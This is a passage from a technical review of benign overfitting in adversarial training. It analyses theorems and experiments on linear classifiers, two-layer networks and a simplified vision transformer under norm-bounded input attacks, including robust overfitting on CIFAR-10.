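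Vilucchio and colleagues also consider an attacker who cannot alter the observed features directly. In this second model, d hidden variables determine the label, and the learner sees p noisy features derived from them. The attacker can change only the hidden variables. When p exceeds d, the classifier can put weight on feature directions that the attacker cannot affect. They relate this to the conditions for benign overfitting, where many unimportant directions absorb the noise. The attacker cannot exploit weight in those directions, though it still adds noise to the score. In the running example, by contrast, the attacker can alter every coordinate that the classifier uses to memorise labels.

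## Simulations, CIFAR-10 images and networks

With the exact formulas, we can check which parts of the theory an experiment tests. Chen and colleagues first ran experiments on artificial data, where every quantity in their theorem is known. They then used photographs, which no Gaussian mixture describes exactly.

### Three rates of signal growth

The artificial data came from a Gaussian mixture with 50 training examples, a label noise rate of 0.1 and a dimension d of up to 2,500. The signal was spread equally across all coordinates, and its length grew as d^0.2, d^0.3 or d^0.4. The attacker could change an input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 or change every coordinate by up to 0.01. Each curve averages ten runs, with 2,000 test examples per run. Training error reached zero in every setting, so the classifiers had fitted the wrong labels too.

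Under the theorem, the excess risk vanishes when the growth exponent is above 1/4. The table compares the simulated curves with the alignment that the idealised formula predicts for the maximum-margin classifier.

| Signal length | Standard and robust risk as d grows | Signal ratio ρ at d = 2,500 | Predicted alignment at d = 500 | Predicted alignment at d = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d^0.2 | fall at first, then rise | 0.46 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
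| d^0.3 | fall steadily to η | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| d^0.4 | fall steadily to η | 10 | 3.7 | 8.0 |

The curves follow the predicted trend for both kinds of attack, but the simulations don't meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires d to be at least a large multiple of n² log(n/δ). Even n² log n alone is about 9,800 here, four times the largest dimension simulated. The theorem also requires d to exceed a large multiple of n‖μ‖². With ‖μ‖ = d^0.3, n‖μ‖² is larger than d until d reaches about 18,000, and with ‖μ‖ = d^0.4 until about 310 million. Within the simulated range, n‖μ‖² falls below d only for ‖μ‖ = d^0.2, from about d = 680, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that growth rate.

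The idealised formula explains why the other two curves fall anyway. It splits 1/a² into three terms, proportional to d/(n‖μ‖⁴), 1/‖μ‖² and n/d. The theorem covers weak signals, for which the first term is the largest. At d = 2,500, that term makes up 59% of the total for d^0.2, but only 18% for d^0.3 and 2% for d^0.4. For d^0.4, 72% comes from the last term, which reflects the effect of fitting wrong labels when the signal is strong. That curve falls mainly because there are more spare dimensions per wrong label, so it supports the analysis of Hashimoto and colleagues at least as much as the theorem it was meant to illustrate.

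The attacks are also too weak to be a severe test of robustness. A Euclidean radius of 0.1 is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation along any direction. For the d^0.2 signal at d = 2,500, an attack of this size raises the predicted risk only from 0.119 to 0.125. A radius of 7 with the d^0.3 signal would be a much harder test. The idealised formulas predict that training would still fit every label under that attack, but the robust risk would be about 0.97, compared with near 0.1 for a classifier that uses the true μ.

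### The effect of a random start

The simulated risk on the d^0.2 curve starts rising before d = 2,500, which is earlier than the formula implies. The predicted alignment grows until d is about 4,900 and only then declines, roughly like d^(−0.1).

The starting weights are a likely cause. The theorem starts training at w = 0, but the simulations start from small random weights, as practitioners usually do. This starting vector has a length of about 1, and after 1,000 steps of size 0.001, the part of w learned from the data is probably no longer than that at d = 2,500. The random part is unrelated to μ, so it reduces the alignment between w and μ by a quarter or more. The reduction grows with d because longer noise vectors need smaller coefficients to fit the same labels, which makes the learned part shorter.

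The same point applies to the simulations over training time. Chen and colleagues fixed d at 200 or 1,000 and tracked the robust risk for 1,000 iterations, with Euclidean radii from 0.01 to 0.2 and coordinatewise radii from 0.001 to 0.02. Larger radii gave a higher robust risk, but at d = 200 and ‖μ‖ = d^0.3 the standard risk curves nearly coincided. At d = 1,000 and ‖μ‖ = d^0.4, the robust risk came close to 0.1 under moderate attacks. Random weights misclassify about half of all inputs, so some improvement during training is inevitable and is weak evidence for the term in the theorem that shrinks with the number of iterations.

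In their supplement, Chen and colleagues repeated the runs with a network that has one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Because no formula gives the worst alteration for such a network, they searched for it with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). Each step moves the input in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls it back if it leaves the permitted radius. Standard and robust risk followed much the same trends as for the linear classifier. PGD can miss a successful attack, so the robust risks measured for networks are lower bounds.

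### Robust overfitting on photographs

On real images, long adversarial training often makes networks less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, against attacks that change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Its robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling.

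The same pattern appeared on three other image collections and for Euclidean attacks, though its size varied widely. On CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean radius of 128/255, the error rose from 28.4% to 31.1%. On ImageNet with changes of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did not remove the effect. Stopping early worked about as well as the more elaborate training methods of the time.

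A linear classifier can behave similarly. One example is the proportional case with ‖μ‖ = 4, n/d = 0.5, a tenth of the labels wrong, and a Euclidean attack of radius 1. As adversarial training moves from the average labelled input to the maximum-margin classifier, the robust risk rises from 0.10 to 0.40, but the standard risk rises only to 0.16. With correct labels, the alignment would fall only from 3.77 to 3.41, so nearly all the damage comes from fitting wrong labels.

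Later work shows that whether adversarial training leads to robust overfitting depends on the radius. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) reports no robust overfitting when the training attack is weak and marked overfitting when it is strong, across several datasets and architectures. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found milder robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 than at larger radii up to 8/255.

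The drop in robust accuracy from the best epoch to the last also depends on the amount of data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 20 million generated images had a robust accuracy of 68.05% at its best epoch and 67.98% at its last, under a 40-step PGD attack at 8/255. This drop is 0.07 percentage points, compared with the eight that Rice and colleagues had measured.

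The cause remains disputed. Wei and colleagues argue that the network first learns features shared by several classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later drops them. Shared features help to rule out the classes that lack them, but they also raise the scores of the wrong classes that have them, which the training loss penalizes. In their experiments, the most robust version of a network consistently relied more on shared features than the final version did. This is a correlation, so other explanations are possible.

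*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that adversarial training learns hard examples mainly by memorising them, and that these examples become harder to learn as the radius grows. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares networks at their most robust epoch with the same networks at the end of training. With standard adversarial training, 10.21% of the test images lost their robustness between these two points, though the final network typically still classified them correctly when unaltered. The paper attributes the loss to fitted noise, which shrinks the distance to the boundary while the useful features remain. Similarly, a linear classifier can keep enough alignment for standard accuracy but too little to withstand an attack.

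### What a Gaussian filter changes

Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether their theorem conflicted with the results of Rice and colleagues. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to CIFAR-10 and kept only the images to which it assigned a high probability. Then they adversarially trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, for 100 epochs, once on airplanes and automobiles alone and once on all ten classes.

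Overfitting was much less severe on the filtered images than on the original ones. With two classes, they describe it as essentially benign. They conclude that the Gaussian shape of the data partly explains the difference.

However, besides changing the shape of the distribution, the filter probably also removes difficult images, and that alone can produce this result. In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), networks trained with PGD attacks on the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 images showed no robust overfitting, even though the images weren't chosen to resemble a Gaussian mixture. Networks trained on 10,000 random images did show robust overfitting, and those trained on the 10,000 hardest showed the most.

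Label errors are a second possibility. An image with a wrong label tends to look unusual for its labelled class. If each labelled class had its own part in the fitted mixture, the filter would remove many of these images, along with the wrong labels whose memorisation the theorem is about. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the classes separately, how many images remained after filtering, what attack radius they used, or whether they also filtered the test images, which would have made the test easier.

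Keeping high-probability images also differs from making the data Gaussian. Under a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the most probable points are those closest to the centre, although a typical sample lies much further out. A filter that favours probable points therefore selects inputs with less noise and so a higher signal-to-noise ratio. This would change little for Gaussian data in high dimension, because nearly all noise vectors have about the same length. Noise lengths vary much more in photographs, so the filter could make the classes substantially easier to separate.

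Training on a random subset of the same size, and on equally difficult images chosen without the mixture, would help to tell these explanations apart. Adding a known share of flipped labels to the filtered images would test the theorem more directly. Chen and colleagues mention no added label noise in this experiment, so their result shows only that robust test accuracy hardly deteriorated late in training, not that a network memorised wrong labels without harm.

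### A theorem for two-layer networks

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) proves that networks can do this on artificial data. The networks have one hidden layer of m units, and the attacks are Euclidean. Each hidden unit applies a function φ to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output adds half of the results and subtracts the other half. Training adjusts only the hidden weights, which start out tiny and in pairs that cancel, so the untrained network outputs zero everywhere.

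The data come from the two-cloud mixture with the same general kind of label noise as in the linear theorem. The noise coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian, and their density must also be strongly log-concave, which means that its logarithm curves downwards at least as fast as that of some Gaussian. For a large constant C, the main conditions are

- d ≥ Cn‖μ‖² and d ≥ Cn²(log(n/δ) + ε²),
- η ≤ 1/C and n ≥ C log(m/δ),
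- ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ) and ε ≤ ‖μ‖,
- a step size of at most 1/(Cd²), and starting weights that are small even compared with that.

The remaining conditions depend on φ. For a smooth function with a slope bounded away from zero, the signal must satisfy ‖μ‖⁴ ≥ Cd. For ReLU and similar functions with a kink, ‖μ‖⁴ need only exceed a multiple of d/n, up to logarithmic factors, but the network must have at least C log(n/δ) hidden units.

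After enough steps, the network then gives every training example its recorded label under attack, with high probability. Its standard risk is at most

η + 2exp(−cn‖μ‖⁴/d),

where c depends on the noise distribution and on C. If ε is at most ‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C, its robust risk is at most

η + 2exp(−c′(‖μ‖²√(n/d)/C − ε)²),

with another such constant c′. The quantity ‖μ‖²√(n/d) is the alignment of a linear classifier when the signal is weak, up to a constant. So the bound has the familiar form of an alignment minus a radius, and it includes the factor √n that is missing from the bound of Chen and colleagues.

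The network theorem also covers linear classifiers, because φ(z) = z meets all the requirements for a smooth φ and makes the network's output linear in the input. Gradient descent on the hidden weights then changes the combined weight vector exactly as gradient descent on a linear classifier would. For Euclidean attacks and signals with ‖μ‖⁴ ≥ Cd, the network theorem therefore gives a sharper result for linear classifiers than the linear theorem does.

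Training works for radii up to ‖μ‖, but the guarantee on robust risk covers only smaller radii. Since d is at least Cn‖μ‖², the signal ratio ρ is at most 1/C, and the largest radius covered is ‖μ‖√ρ/C. The guarantee can cover a fixed, small fraction of ‖μ‖ only if ρ does not shrink as the dimension grows. Between the two limits, the theorem still guarantees a perfect robust fit to the training set and a low standard risk, but not a low robust risk. At these radii, a linear classifier can have poor robust accuracy even when its standard accuracy is high.

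The proof relies partly on the altered training examples staying close to the space spanned by the original ones. The network initially outputs zero, so altering an example doesn't change its loss, and Wang and colleagues leave the examples unaltered in the first step. After that, both the hidden weights and the attacks are nearly linear combinations of training inputs. The inner product of an altered example with μ therefore stays on the order of ‖μ‖², even when ε is nearly as large as ‖μ‖. The rest of the proof resembles the linear one, including a lemma showing that the examples' influences on each step stay within a constant factor of one another.

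Wang and colleagues call the claim of Chen and colleagues questionable because Chen and colleagues' paper does not show that the robust training error is small. For Euclidean attacks, this missing step is easy to supply because the training margin is far above any constant attack radius. For p above 2, the linear theorem assumes a robust fit.

Wang and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units on 100 simulated examples, with a tenth of the labels flipped and all of the signal in one coordinate. They varied ‖μ‖ from 1 to 10 and d from 1,000 to 18,000, and kept ε at a tenth of ‖μ‖. Robust training accuracy was 100%. They report that standard accuracy broke down when d was of order ‖μ‖⁴, and robust accuracy when d was of order ‖μ‖², as their bounds suggest.

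The second pattern is hard to establish from this range. In a linear classifier, the limit on d grows like ‖μ‖² only when the attack is much larger than the noise along w, and here ε is at most 1, the noise's standard deviation. For weaker attacks, the linear formula predicts a boundary that grows almost as fast as ‖μ‖⁴. Other runs match the theorem more clearly. With d at 1,000 and ε at a tenth of ‖μ‖, the robust training loss went to zero while the robust test error approached 0.1. Weaker signals, more dimensions or stronger attacks increased the robust error.

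### Larger radii in a simplified vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and weights them using a mechanism called attention. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse a small version with one attention layer and a fixed linear output.

Their data differ from the two-cloud mixture. Each example consists of patches, one of which contains only the signal, μ₊ for one class and μ₋ for the other. These two vectors are orthogonal and have the same length ‖μ‖. The other patches contain Gaussian noise that is orthogonal to both signals and has variance σ² per coordinate. Every label is correct, so "overfitting" here means fitting the noise patches rather than memorising wrong labels. The attacker may change every patch by a Euclidean distance of up to τ.

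The central quantity is the signal-to-noise ratio SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). Under further conditions on size and initialisation, training brings the robust training loss below a chosen target, and the robust test error is then at most

exp(−C·d·SNR²(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²).

The theorem has two cases. For τ up to the order of ‖μ‖/log d_h, where d_h is the width of the attention layer, the network learns to attend to the signal patch, and n·SNR² only has to stay above a constant. For larger τ, up to the order of ‖μ‖, the attack overwhelms the training signal for attention, so all patches keep nearly equal weight and the transformer behaves like a linear model. n·SNR² must then be at least of the order of one divided by the target loss.

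Substituting ‖μ‖²/σ² for d·SNR² makes the bound comparable with the linear results, since the exponent is then proportional to (‖μ‖ − τ)²/σ². For a trained linear classifier on the two-cloud mixture, a − ε replaces ‖μ‖ − ε, and a is usually well below ‖μ‖.

Two features of the theorem close that gap. The first is the lower limit on the signal ratio. With unit noise variance, n·SNR² is exactly ρ. For correct labels, the idealised linear formula gives

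a/‖μ‖ = √(ρ/(1 + ρ)),

so if ρ stays above a constant, the radius withstood does not fall below a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖ in any dimension. If ρ is large, as the second case requires for a small target loss, that fraction approaches 1. The linear theorem of Chen and colleagues instead keeps ρ small and lets it go to zero whenever ‖μ‖ grows more slowly than √d.

The second feature is that no labels are flipped. A large ρ helps only because no example contradicts the signal. In the linear mixture with ρ = 100, flipping a tenth of the labels lowers the fraction from 0.995 to 0.13. The transformer acts like a linear model at these larger radii, so flipped labels would probably limit it similarly, but the theorem does not cover that case.

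The formula also cannot hold all the way to τ = ‖μ‖. The two signals are at right angles, so each lies ‖μ‖/√2, or about 0.71‖μ‖, from their midpoint. An attacker with that radius can move the signal patch to the midpoint for both classes. The altered images then carry no information about the class, and every classifier has a robust error of at least one half. The constant hidden in "up to the order of ‖μ‖" must therefore be below 0.71. Zhang and colleagues prove a weaker limit, an error of at least 0.25 once τ reaches ‖μ‖, and call their radius almost tight.

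Their main experiments use a much smaller radius, 5% of ‖μ‖. On artificial data with 2 to 22 training examples of 16 patches each, test accuracy was high where n·SNR² exceeded a roughly constant value. They report the same pattern for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, after scaling each image to a fixed length and adding Gaussian noise to set the SNR.
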